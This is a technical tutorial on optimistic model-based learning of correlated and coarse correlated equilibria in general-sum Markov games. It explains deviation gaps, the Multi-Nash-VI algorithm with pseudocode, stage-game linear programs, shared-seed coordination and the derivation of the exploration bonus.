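# Optimistic model-based learning of correlated equilibria in general-sum Markov games

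## Markov games, correlated equilibria and the gain from deviating

A Markov game is a mathematical model in which several players act at the same time, step by step, in an environment that changes with their actions. Each player collects its own rewards. In a *general-sum* game these need not cancel out, so the players may be rivals, partners or a mixture of both. Optimistic model-based learning is a method for finding a stable way to play such a game when nobody knows in advance how the environment will respond. A learner directs all the players through many practice episodes and uses them to estimate how likely each change of the environment is. It then plans with values deliberately set too high, to allow for errors in those estimates. It looks for a correlated equilibrium, which is a rule for coordinating the players that no player can gain by departing from alone. *A Sharp Analysis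 of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gave the first algorithms that provably do this for any number of players within a bounded number of episodes.

### The game and its values

Shapley (1953) introduced the Markov game model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists when two players have exactly opposed interests (a *zero-sum* game). Fink later extended the result to general-sum games with more players, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

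In an episodic Markov game, each episode lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon. There are $S$ states and $m$ players, and player $i$ has $A_i$ actions. Every episode begins in the same state $s_1$. At step $h$ all players see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose their actions, which form one of $\prod_i A_i$ possible joint actions $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$. Player $i$ then receives a reward $r_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)$ between 0 and 1, and the next state is drawn from the distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf a)$. The learner does not know these transition probabilities. Most of the theory treats the rewards as known, and Liu and colleagues point out that rewards are easier to learn than transitions.

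A very small example comes from *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*. Two players share an environment that is either rich or poor. Each can cooperate, which costs the cooperator 1 and brings the other player a benefit, or defect, which costs nothing. The benefit is larger in the rich state. In one version of the game, the next state is rich only if both players have just cooperated. The original runs for infinitely many rounds, but an episodic variant is easy to make: let $H=2$, start in the rich state, and set the benefit to 3 when rich and 1.5 when poor. Two players who always cooperate then earn 2 each at the first step and 2 each at the second. (Payoffs here run from −1 to 3. Adding 1 and dividing by 4 would bring them into the standard range without changing who gains from what.)

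A joint policy $\pi$ gives, for each step and state, a probability distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ over joint actions. Because the distribution covers whole joint actions, it can tie one player's choice to another's. If instead each player randomizes independently, $\pi$ is a *product policy*. The value $V^{\pi}_{h,i}(s)$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect from step $h$ to the end, starting in state $s$, when everyone follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)$ is the same expectation when the players take joint action $\mathbf a$ at step $h$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

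$$Q^{\pi}_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)=r_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V^{\pi}_{h+1,i}(s'),\qquad V^{\pi}_{h,i}(s)=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a).$$

Players earn no reward after the last step, so $V^{\pi}_{H+1,i}=0$, and one can compute every value by working backwards from there. In the two-state example with both players cooperating, the step-2 value is 2 in the rich state and 0.5 in the poor one. A player who defects once, at the first step, earns 3 instead of 2 but moves both players to the poor state, for a total of 3.5 instead of 4.

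### Which deviations each equilibrium forbids

A traffic light is the usual example of a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and their payoffs are as follows (first driver's, then second driver's).

| | Second driver stops | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver stops** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 1 |
| **First driver goes** | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green can infer that the other sees red, so going gives a payoff of 1 and stopping only 0.25. A driver who sees red can infer that the other is about to go, so stopping gives 0.5 and going gives 0. Both drivers therefore obey the light out of self-interest, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. Independent coin flips could not coordinate them this way, because each driver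 would still go half of the time, but both would go at once a quarter of the time.

A formal definition must specify what a disobedient player may do. Liu and colleagues use a *strategy modification* $\phi$. For each step $h$ and state $s$, it contains a function $\phi_{h,s}$ that maps each action recommended to player $i$ to the action it plays. Under the modified policy $\phi\diamond\pi$, whenever $\pi$ selects $(a_1,\dots,a_i,\dots,a_m)$, player $i$ plays $\phi_{h,s}(a_i)$ and all the others play as recommended. Player $i$ sees only its own recommendation, though it may draw conclusions from it, as the drivers do.

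A joint policy is a *correlated equilibrium* (CE) if no player can raise its value by any strategy modification. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE) if no player can do better by ignoring all recommendations and following a policy of its own while the others keep playing their part of $\pi$. A player considering a deviation must commit to it before seeing any recommendation under a CCE, but can choose after seeing the recommendation under a CE. A *Nash equilibrium* is a product policy from which no player gains by switching to another policy of its own.

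Every Nash equilibrium is a CE. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy, so the players' choices are independent and a recommendation to player $i$ carries no information about what the others will do. Modifying the recommendations, for example by replacing "stop" with "go", therefore amounts to playing a different independent policy, and no player can gain from that in a Nash equilibrium. Every CE is also a CCE. A player who uses a constant modification, where $\phi_{h,s}(a)$ is the same action for every $a$, ignores the recommendations. To show that a policy is a CCE, it is enough to rule out gains from constant modifications, because a player facing a fixed joint policy always has a deterministic best reply that depends only on the step and the state. A CE rules out gains from all modifications, including constant ones.

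Not every CE is a Nash equilibrium, and not every CCE is a CE. The traffic light is a CE but not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' choices depend on each other. An example of a CCE that is not a CE needs a third action, since the two notions coincide with two actions and a single step (there, "always go" differs from obeying only on red). Suppose each driver can also turn back, for a payoff of 0, and a driver who faces someone turning back gets the same payoff as if that car had stopped. One time in ten, the light now tells both drivers to turn back, and it otherwise works as before. Obeying has an expected payoff of 0.675, always going has 0.55, and the other fixed choices have less, so the light is still a CCE. But a driver told to turn back knows that the road is clear. The modification "go when told to turn back, otherwise obey" has an expected payoff of 0.775, so the light is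 not a CE. A CCE can thus contain recommendations that a player would do better to ignore after hearing them, which is a reason to prefer a CE if the players will see their recommendations before they act.

Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, later tied it to the Bayesian view that one can assign a probability to anything, including a player's choice of strategy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, credit the coarse version to Moulin and Vial (1978) together with Aumann's later paper. Both notions are appealing partly because linear programming finds a CE or a CCE of a one-step game in polynomial time, whereas a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is hard to compute in the worst case, even when the game is fully known. A CE and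 a CCE always exist, because a Nash equilibrium always exists and is also both of these. The choice between the notions matters much less in two-player zero-sum games, because if each player randomizes independently using its own marginal distribution from a CCE, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

### The deviation gap

A learner with limited data cannot expect to find an exact equilibrium, so it needs a measure of how far a policy falls short. That measure is the *deviation gap*, the most that any player could gain by departing from $\pi$, counted from the start state:

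$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\pi)=\max_{i}\,\max_{\phi}\,\bigl(V^{\phi\diamond\pi}_{1,i}-V^{\pi}_{1,i}\bigr)(s_1).$$

For a CCE, the best modification gives way to the best policy that player $i$ could follow on its own. Liu and colleagues write the value of that policy as $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$, where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the others' part of $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{CCE}}(\pi)=\max_{i}\,\bigl(V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{1,i}-V^{\pi}_{1,i}\bigr)(s_1).$$

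A policy whose CE or CCE gap is at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CE or CCE, respectively. The CE gap is never negative, because changing nothing counts as a modification. The CCE gap can be negative, as with the altered traffic light, where it is −0.125 while the CE gap is 0.1. The exact definitions in Liu and colleagues require that no player gain from any state at any step, but the approximate versions only limit the gain from the start state $s_1$. An approximate equilibrium may therefore contain poor recommendations in states that the players would hardly ever reach, whether or not they deviate.

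The maximum over modifications looks forbidding. Player $i$ has $A_i^{A_iSH}$ of them, which is already 531,441 for three actions, two states and two steps. Backward computation removes this difficulty, because the player can pick the best replacement separately for each step, state and recommendation. Write $D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s)$ for the best-deviation value, the most that player $i$ can expect from step $h$ onwards by modifying its recommendations, and $\mathbf a_{-i}$ for the actions of the others. Then

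$$D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s)=\sum_{a_i}\max_{b}\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\pi_h(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}\mid s)\Bigl[r_{h,i}(s,b,\mathbf a_{-i})+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,b,\mathbf a_{-i})\,D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}(s')\Bigr].$$

For the CCE version the player must use one action $b$ for all recommendations, so the maximum moves in front of the first sum. Chen and colleagues give the equation in that form. (Some definitions also let the replacement depend on the history of play, as Cai, Luo and colleagues (2024) do in *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*.)

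The main obstacle is the factor $P_h$ inside the brackets. A learner can estimate the value of obeying $\pi$ without a model of the environment, by playing $\pi$ many times and averaging the rewards. But the value of the best deviation depends on what happens after joint actions that $\pi$ itself may never produce. In the example of the two cooperating players, obeying is worth 4 to each. The best deviation is to cooperate first and defect at the second step, which yields 2 + 3 = 5, so the gap is 1. That calculation relies on knowing that the environment turns poor after a single defection. If it instead stays rich with some unknown probability $q$, defecting at both steps is worth $4.5+1.5q$. This is the better deviation once $q$ exceeds one third, and the gap then climbs from 1 towards 2 as $q$ increases. The learner can't estimate $q$ from episodes of mutual cooperation, however many it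 records.

One remedy is to replace the true probabilities with estimates. The learned model $\hat P$ records the fraction of times each next state followed a given joint action in a given state at a given step. These frequencies may be far off where the joint action has occurred only a few times, and there are none where it has never occurred. It is especially harmful if the learned model makes a profitable deviation look worse than it is, because the computed gap will then be too small and the policy will be mistaken for an equilibrium. The learner therefore needs an estimate at least as large as the true best-deviation value, and optimism is one way to get it.

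### Optimism with one player and with several

A single agent can choose among slot machines with unknown average payouts as follows. For each machine, it takes the average payout so far and adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries the machine more often. It then plays the machine with the highest total. If the bonuses are large enough, each total is probably above the machine's true average, so the highest total is probably above the best machine's true average. The chosen machine's true average then falls short of the best by at most the amount the agent overrated it. If that amount is small, the agent does nearly as well as possible, and if it is large, the agent is about to gather data on the machine it misjudged. Chen and colleagues trace this principle to Lai and Robbins (1985) and describe how Azar and others extended it in 2017 to environments with changing states, where the agent adds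 a bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state.

This argument assumes a single optimal value that does not depend on the agent's current behavior. When several players have different interests, there is no such value. The crossing without the "turn back" option has three Nash equilibria. The first driver always goes and earns 1 in the first equilibrium, and always stops and earns 0.5 in the second. In the third, each driver goes with probability 0.6 and earns 0.4. The traffic light adds a fourth possible value for the first driver, 0.75. An upper bound on the first driver's "optimal value" therefore has no clear meaning, and neither does convergence to that value.

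Earlier attempts to extend single-agent methods to games had this problem. Greenwald and Hall proposed correlated Q-learning in 2003. Their method updates estimates of the action values from experience and, where a single agent would take the best action, computes a correlated equilibrium of the current estimates. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) report in *Correlated Q-Learning* that it learned equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games. They proved convergence only for certain variants, and only in zero-sum and common-interest games. Players in these games do have a natural common target, which is a unique equilibrium value in zero-sum games and an outcome that everyone likes best in common-interest games.

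In each episode, the optimistic method for general-sum games computes a joint policy $\pi$ that is an equilibrium of the inflated values. Its guarantee requires each player's inflated value at the start to be at least the value of that player's best deviation against $\pi$, and no longer refers to an optimal value. However, $\pi$ changes from episode to episode, is usually randomized, and depends on the data used for the estimates. Liu and colleagues note that the techniques of the single-agent analysis therefore do not carry over directly.

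Inflation also accounts for deviations that nobody has tried. Before any data arrive, the method values every joint action at $H$, the highest possible total reward. Suppose that the two players in the rich and poor environment have always cooperated. A lone defection is untested and still valued at $H$, so a player appears to gain by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium under the inflated values, and the method has to compute another policy. As visits accumulate and the values fall, the method can settle on a policy only if no player would gain by switching to an untested action, even at its inflated value.

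Research on learning in games also uses "optimistic" for methods that anticipate the other players' behaviour, a sense unrelated to exploration or bonuses for uncertainty. In *follow-the-regularized-leader* methods, each player keeps a running score of how well each of its actions would have done so far and shifts probability towards the actions with high scores, while an extra term prevents abrupt jumps. The optimistic variant counts the most recent payoffs a second time, as a guess at the next ones. This guess tends to be good if all players use the same slowly changing method, because each round then resembles the one before.

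The convergence rates for the two kinds of optimism are easy to confuse. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) proved in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* that with an optimistic method of this second kind the CCE gap shrinks at the rate $O(\log T/T)$, improving on the best earlier rate of $O((\log T)^5/T)$. Here $T$ counts rounds of updating, and in every round each player has access to exact expected rewards and transition probabilities. They leave the case in which players must learn the game by playing it to future work. The constants are also large. For two players with two actions each and a horizon of two, the size of the games in their own experiments, the proved bound falls below 1 only after roughly 12 million rounds. Cai and colleagues obtained a rate of $\log^2(T)/T$ for the stronger CE under the same kind of access. They also state that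 when the players have to learn everything about the game through interaction, the best possible rate is $T^{-1/2}$. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, reaching a gap of 0.01 then takes on the order of 10,000 episodes of play, compared with about 100 rounds of calculation in a known game.

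## Running the algorithm step by step

Liu and colleagues call their algorithm for any number of players *Multi-Nash-VI*, short for multiplayer optimistic Nash value iteration. Despite the name, it can search for a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE, depending on which kind the learner computes at each state. In each episode, the learner first plans a joint policy from the data collected so far. The players then follow that policy once while the learner records what happens.

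### One episode of planning and play

For each player $i$, the learner keeps an upper value $\overline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)$ and a lower value $\underline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)$ of every joint action. It also keeps the visit count $N_h(s,\mathbf a)$, the number of times the players have taken joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and records how often each next state followed. In the listing below, β(n) is the bonus after n visits.

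```
for every step h, state s, joint action a and player i:
    upperQ[h,i](s,a) = H
    lowerQ[h,i](s,a) = 0
    N[h](s,a) = 0
upperV[H+1,i](s) = lowerV[H+1,i](s) = 0 for every s and i
smallest = H;  π_out = any joint policy

repeat for K episodes:

    # 1. Plan, from the last step back to the first
    for h = H, H-1, ..., 1:
        for every state s:
            for every joint action a with N[h](s,a) > 0:
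                for every player i:
                    up   = Σ_s' P̂[h](s'|s,a) * upperV[h+1,i](s')
                    down = Σ_s' P̂[h](s'|s,a) * lowerV[h+1,i](s')
                    b    = β(N[h](s,a))
                    upperQ[h,i](s,a) = min(r[h,i](s,a) + up   + b, H)
                    lowerQ[h,i](s,a) = max(r[h,i](s,a) + down - b, 0)

            π[h](.|s) = EQUILIBRIUM(upperQ[h,1](s,.), ..., upperQ[h,m](s,.))

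            for every player i:
                upperV[h,i](s) = Σ_a π[h](a|s) * upperQ[h,i](s,a)
                lowerV[h,i](s) = Σ_a π[h](a|s) * lowerQ[h,i](s,a)

    # 2. Remember the policy with the smallest certificate
    certificate = max over i of (upperV[1,i](s1) - lowerV[1,i](s1))
    if certificate < smallest:
        smallest = certificate;  π_out = π

    # 3. Play one episode and update the learned model
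    s = s1
    for h = 1, ..., H:
        draw a from π[h](.|s); each player takes its part of a
        observe the next state s'
        add 1 to N[h](s,a) and to N[h](s,a,s')
        P̂[h](.|s,a) = N[h](s,a,.) / N[h](s,a)
        s = s'

return π_out
```

A joint action keeps its starting values of $H$ and 0 while its visit count is zero, so the learner never has to estimate transition probabilities without data. The first few visits usually don't change these values either, because the bonus alone exceeds $H$ and the caps apply.

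For example, suppose $H=5$ and the players have taken a joint action 1,000 times at step 3, with a reward of 0.5 to player 1. The action led 750 times to a state where player 1 has an upper value of 3 and a lower value of 1, and 250 times to a state where these values are 2 and 0. With a bonus of 0.7, the new upper value is $0.5+2.75+0.7=3.95$ and the new lower value is $0.5+0.75-0.7=0.55$. The bonus is the same for every player because it depends on a shared count, but the gap between upper and lower values can differ because each player has its own values at the next step.

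In every episode, the learner repeats this calculation for every joint action the players have tried, including those they did not take in the previous episode. A change in the estimates for the last step therefore affects the policy for the first step in the next episode.

Once the learner has updated the upper and lower values of every joint action at a state, it computes an equilibrium $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ and averages those values over it. It uses these averages, $\overline V_{h,i}(s)$ and $\underline V_{h,i}(s)$, to calculate the values at step $h-1$. Each policy's certificate is the largest difference, over players, between the upper and lower values at the start state. After the last episode, the learner returns the policy with the smallest certificate.

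### Computing an equilibrium at each state

The subroutine EQUILIBRIUM solves a one-step game, the *stage game*, in which player $i$'s payoff for joint action $\mathbf a$ is its upper value $u_i(\mathbf a)=\overline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)$. All later steps enter only through these numbers. The unknowns are the probabilities $x(\mathbf a)$ of the joint actions, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. For a CE they must also satisfy

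$$\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}x(a,\mathbf a_{-i})\bigl[u_i(b,\mathbf a_{-i})-u_i(a,\mathbf a_{-i})\bigr]\le 0\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and all actions } a\neq b.$$

The left-hand side is what player $i$ gains by playing $b$ whenever it hears $a$, multiplied by the probability of hearing $a$. With four actions, a player has $4^4=256$ strategy modifications in a stage game, but only 12 constraints are needed because the gain from any modification is the sum of the gains from single replacements. If no single replacement gives a positive gain, no modification does.

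For a CCE, player $i$ has to choose one action for all recommendations, which leaves one constraint per action:

$$\sum_{\mathbf a}x(\mathbf a)\bigl[u_i(b,\mathbf a_{-i})-u_i(\mathbf a)\bigr]\le 0\qquad\text{for every player } i\text{ and every action } b.$$

Both sets of constraints are linear in $x$, so a standard linear programming solver can find a solution. With three players and four actions each, there are 64 unknowns and either $3\cdot4\cdot3=36$ constraints for a CE or $3\cdot4=12$ for a CCE.

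| | Joint actions (unknowns) | CE constraints | CCE constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 players, 4 actions each | 64 | 36 | 12 |
| 6 players, 4 actions each | 4,096 | 72 | 24 |
| 10 players, 4 actions each | 1,048,576 | 120 | 40 |

*A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) points out that a CE and a CCE need the same number of constraints only if every player has exactly two actions. Otherwise a CE needs more, but this is a weak reason to settle for a CCE, because both have the same number of unknowns, which soon far exceeds the number of constraints. The number of unknowns is also the main limit of the algorithm. It quadruples with each additional four-action player, and *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this growth the "curse of multiagent". Storing the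 resulting policy is a smaller problem. According to *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010), Germano and Lugosi showed in 2007 that every game has a CE that uses at most $1+\sum_i A_i(A_i-1)$ joint actions. With four actions per player, that is 37 of the 64 joint actions for three players and 121 of more than a million for ten.

A stage game often has many equilibria, and the guarantee of Liu and colleagues holds whichever one the solver returns. At the crossing with the traffic light, the two drivers' total payoff in a CE ranges from 0.8, when each independently goes with probability 0.6, to 1.5, when they follow the light. The learner can select among equilibria by giving the solver an objective. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that any linear function, such as the players' total payoff, can be maximized over all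 CEs or CCEs in time polynomial in the number of joint actions.

A Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomize independently, so $x(\mathbf a)$ must be a product of one probability per player, and the problem is no longer linear. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) note in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*, even approximately and with only two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest ones. Liu and colleagues prove the same bound on the number of episodes for Nash equilibria, CEs and CCEs, but a Nash equilibrium takes more computing time.

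The computation is moderate if there are few players. With three players, four actions each, 20 states and 10 steps, the learner keeps 12,800 visit counts, and one backward pass takes about 1.5 million multiplications and up to 200 linear programs. Over 10,000 episodes this could come to two million linear programs, but many of them are avoidable. In a state that nobody has visited at a given step, all payoffs equal $H$, so every distribution is an equilibrium. If no upper value at a state has changed since the previous episode, the old solution still holds. At the last step, only the state where the latest episode ended can need a new solution.

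### Why the upper values alone choose the policy

The upper value is an optimistic bound on what player $i$ could get by deviating, and the lower value is a cautious estimate of what it gets by obeying. The learner needs only the upper values to choose $\pi$, because it only has to make sure that no deviation looks profitable under them. A lower value close to 0 may just mean that data are missing, so using lower values to choose $\pi$ would steer the players towards what they already know.

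The learner uses the lower values to measure progress. It averages them over the same $\pi$ as the upper values, so the difference $\overline V_{h,i}(s)-\underline V_{h,i}(s)$ is an average over the joint actions that the players are about to take. The players will most often take the joint actions with the most weight in this average, so playing $\pi$ tends to reduce the difference.

The upper values also decide what the players explore. Suppose two players each choose A or B in a one-step game ($H=1$). Many trials have shown that (A, A) gives each player 0.75, while (A, B) and (B, B) give 0, ignoring the small bonuses that remain on these joint actions. Nobody has tried (B, A), so its upper value is 1 for both players. This rules out (A, A), because player 1 would switch to B, as with the untested defection in the rich and poor environment. Player 2 always prefers A, which gives 0.75 or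 1 instead of 0, so the only CE is (B, A) and the learner must try it. If its reward turns out to be 0, its upper value falls with repeated trials, and (A, A) becomes an equilibrium again once that value drops to 0.75.

The method does not test every combination. Suppose instead that (A, B) and (B, A) are known to give no reward, and (B, B) is untested. A player who switches alone from (A, A) now gets nothing, so (A, A) is an equilibrium of the stage game. The learner may recommend it forever and never discover that (B, B) gives each player a reward of 1. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires a policy from which no single player gains by deviating. If the solver chooses the equilibrium with the highest total of upper values, it picks (B, B), and the players observe its reward.

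In a game with several steps, uncertainty about later steps has the same effect. A joint action that the players have taken thousands of times can still have a high upper value because it leads to a state they have explored little.

Upper values can rise again from one episode to the next. A single-agent learner can safely keep the lowest upper value computed so far for each action, but that would be a mistake here. A bound of about 0.5, computed while the first driver always stops, would be far too low if the learner later settles on the equilibrium in which that driver always goes.

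### From VI-ULCB to Multi-Nash-VI

VI-ULCB (value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds), the first algorithm of this family, used the lower values as well as the upper ones to choose the policy. Bai and Jin (2020) introduced it for two-player zero-sum games in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. In these games, one player tries to maximize the total reward and the other tries to minimize it. A low estimate is therefore optimistic for the second player, so VI-ULCB uses the upper values for the first player and the lower values for the second.

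Each player's best action under its own estimates depends on what the other player does. Bai and Jin therefore asked for two policies that are best replies to each other, which is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Because the upper and lower values differ, the stage game is general-sum even though the original game is zero-sum. VI-ULCB needs few episodes but has to solve a PPAD-hard problem at every state. Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, usually solves it quickly in practice. They also offered an alternative that explores first and then solves only zero-sum games. It runs in polynomial time, but the bound on its total deviation gaps over $T$ steps of play grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

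Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, removed the obstacle by computing a CCE of the stage game instead. Their analysis required only that neither player could gain by switching to a fixed action under its own optimistic estimates, which a CCE ensures. They mention that a CCE can be found by linear programming or by simulating repeated play of the stage game. In the simulation, each player uses a *no-regret* method, which does nearly as well over time as the best fixed action would have done, and their average play approaches a CCE. This is not enough for a CE, which forbids gains from replacing one particular action with another. Ahunbay and Bichler point out that common no-regret methods do not rule out those gains.

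Xie and colleagues also found that equilibria of general-sum games are unstable. Two stage games whose payoffs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ can have CCEs whose values differ by more than 1. One more observation can therefore change the computed policy abruptly, so a jump in a player's value between episodes does not necessarily indicate a programming error. However, a CCE of either game is a $2\varepsilon$-approximate CCE of the other, so small payoff errors have little effect on the equilibrium property. Rounding errors in the solver also have little effect. If a player could still gain $\eta$ by deviating in each stage game, the upper value at the start understates the value of its best deviation by at most $H\eta$.

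Liu and colleagues used the CCE computation in their two-player zero-sum algorithm, Nash-VI, then extended the method to general-sum games, where each player has its own rewards and therefore its own upper values. The extended algorithm therefore no longer uses lower values to choose the policy. Nash-DQN, a more recent related algorithm, uses neural networks instead of tables. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with suitable settings it reduces in small games to a version of Nash-VI that explores by occasionally taking random actions. The proof of efficient learning covers only the versions that explore with bonuses.

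### Following a correlated policy

During learning, one program controls all the players, so it can draw a joint action from $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ and give each player its action. Players who later act on their own need some other way to coordinate.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players don't need to correlate their actions, because each can use its own marginal policy, the probabilities of its own actions under $\pi$. If a CCE of a zero-sum stage game gives the first player an expected payoff of $v$, that player cannot get more than $v$ from any fixed action against the second player's marginal policy. Likewise, the second player cannot push the payoff below $v$ with any fixed action against the first player's marginal policy. Each marginal policy therefore guarantees $v$ on its own, so Nash-VI returns the two marginal policies.

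This fails in general-sum games. If the two drivers replace the traffic light with independent coin flips, each driver's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.4375. The coin flips aren't an equilibrium either, since a driver could raise that payoff to 0.5 by always going.

The players therefore need a shared signal. In the textbook account, which *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) follows, a trusted intermediary draws the joint action and privately tells each player its own part. In a Markov game, the intermediary must do this at every step. A common source of random numbers requires less communication. If all players know $\pi$, see the same state and use the same random number, they can work out the same joint action, and each takes its own part. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021)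 replaces the intermediary with a common random seed. *V-Learning* (2021) needs only one message to all players, announcing the seed before play begins. The players in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) draw a shared sequence of random bits before the game starts.

A public seed lets each player work out everyone's recommendations, which is a problem if players might disobey. Suppose the traffic light shows red to both drivers a quarter of the time, and otherwise shows green to one of them, chosen by a fair coin flip. A driver who sees red then believes there is a 0.4 probability that the other also has red. Stopping and going both have an expected payoff of 0.4, so the light is a CE. But a driver who can compute the other's signal from the seed will go whenever both have red, which raises that driver's expected payoff by 0.1875. Recommendations therefore have to be private unless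 the players are certain to run the agreed program, in which case a public seed is suitable.

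## Setting the size of the bonus

The bonus has to be large enough that errors in the learned model never push an upper value below the best-deviation value it is supposed to bound. It should not be much larger, because that slows learning. For general-sum games, the bonus that Liu and colleagues prove sufficient is about $\sqrt S$ times the single-agent bonus, which leads to an extra factor of $S$ in the number of episodes.

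### What the bonus must cover

Write $\hat P_hV(s,\mathbf a)$ for the average of $V$ over next states under the learned model, and $P_hV(s,\mathbf a)$ for the true average. If the players take joint action $\mathbf a$ and player $i$ deviates as well as it can from the next step on, it expects $r_{h,i}+P_hD^{\pi}_{h+1,i}$. The upper value is $r_{h,i}+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1,i}+\beta$, unless the cap at $H$ applies. The difference between the two is

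$$\hat P_h\bigl(\overline V_{h+1,i}-D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}\bigr)+(\hat P_h-P_h)D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}+\beta .$$

The first term cannot be negative if the upper values at the next step are at least as large as the best-deviation values there, which the next section proves by working backwards. The bonus then only has to offset the second term, the error from averaging the best-deviation value under the learned model. The lower value leads to the same requirement, with the value of obeying $\pi$ in place of $D^{\pi}$.

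Suppose first that someone had fixed the function $V$ before the players collected any data. Each of the $N$ visits draws a next state, so $\hat P_hV$ is an average of $N$ independent numbers between 0 and $H$, and $P_hV$ is their expectation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its expectation, gives

$$\Pr\bigl(|(\hat P_h-P_h)V|\ge x\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2Nx^2}{H^2}\right).$$

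The right-hand side equals $\delta$ when $x=H\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$. The bound must hold for every combination of state, joint action, step and visit count, and there are $S\prod_iA_i\,T$ of these over $T=KH$ total steps of play. If the bound fails for each combination with probability at most $p/(S\prod_iA_i\,T)$, it holds for all of them with probability at least $1-p$. The logarithm then becomes roughly $\iota=\ln(S\prod_iA_i\,T/p)$, and the bonus is of order $H\sqrt{\iota/N}$. The factor $\iota$ grows slowly: with 10 states, 4 joint actions, a million steps and $p=0.05$ it is 20.5, and a hundred times as many steps would add only 4.6.

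The visit count is random and depends on what the learner has seen, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. Liu and colleagues therefore imagine that the environment draws a list of $K$ next states for every state, joint action and step before play begins, then reveals one entry per visit. The learner would see no difference, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first $n$ entries of each list, for every $n$.

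### Why the target depends on the data

The best-deviation value depends on $\pi$, which the learner computed from the learned model, so it is not fixed in advance. Its connection to $\hat P_h$ is indirect, since the policy for the steps after $h$ uses only the transition estimates for those later steps. But the transitions at step $h$ determine which states the players reach next, and so how often they can try each joint action there. Those visit counts set the later bonuses, which influence the policy. The best-deviation value can therefore be high in the same states whose probability $\hat P_h$ underestimates.

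For example, suppose that a joint action leads to one of ten equally likely states, that the players have taken it 1,000 times, and that $H=10$. Let $V$ be 10 in five of these states and 0 in the other five. If someone chose the five states in advance, the error $|(\hat P-P)V|$ is about 0.13 on average. If someone instead looks at the observed frequencies first and assigns 10 to every state that appeared less often than expected and 0 to the rest, the average error is about 0.38, and $(\hat P-P)V$ is always negative, which is the harmful direction. The second error is three times the first, and for $S$ equally likely states the ratio is about $\sqrt{S-1}$.

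It is possible to protect against every such choice at once. The error is largest for a function that equals $H$ on some set of states and 0 on the rest, and there are $2^S$ such sets. Allowing each of them a failure probability of $\delta/2^S$ in Hoeffding's inequality adds $S\ln 2$ to the logarithm, which gives

$$\max_{0\le V\le H}|(\hat P_h-P_h)V|\;\le\;H\sqrt{\frac{S\ln 2+\iota}{2N}} .$$

The left-hand side is $H/2$ times the total error of $\hat P_h$, added up over all next states. Liu and colleagues use the simpler form

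$$\beta=c\,H\sqrt{\frac{S\iota}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant that they do not specify. Because the bound holds for all functions $V$, it covers every player and every policy, including one that the learner picked after seeing the data. That generality is what the factor $\sqrt S$ pays for. It may be more than necessary, since the proof does not show that the equilibrium solver ever picks such an unlucky policy. It only has to allow for one.

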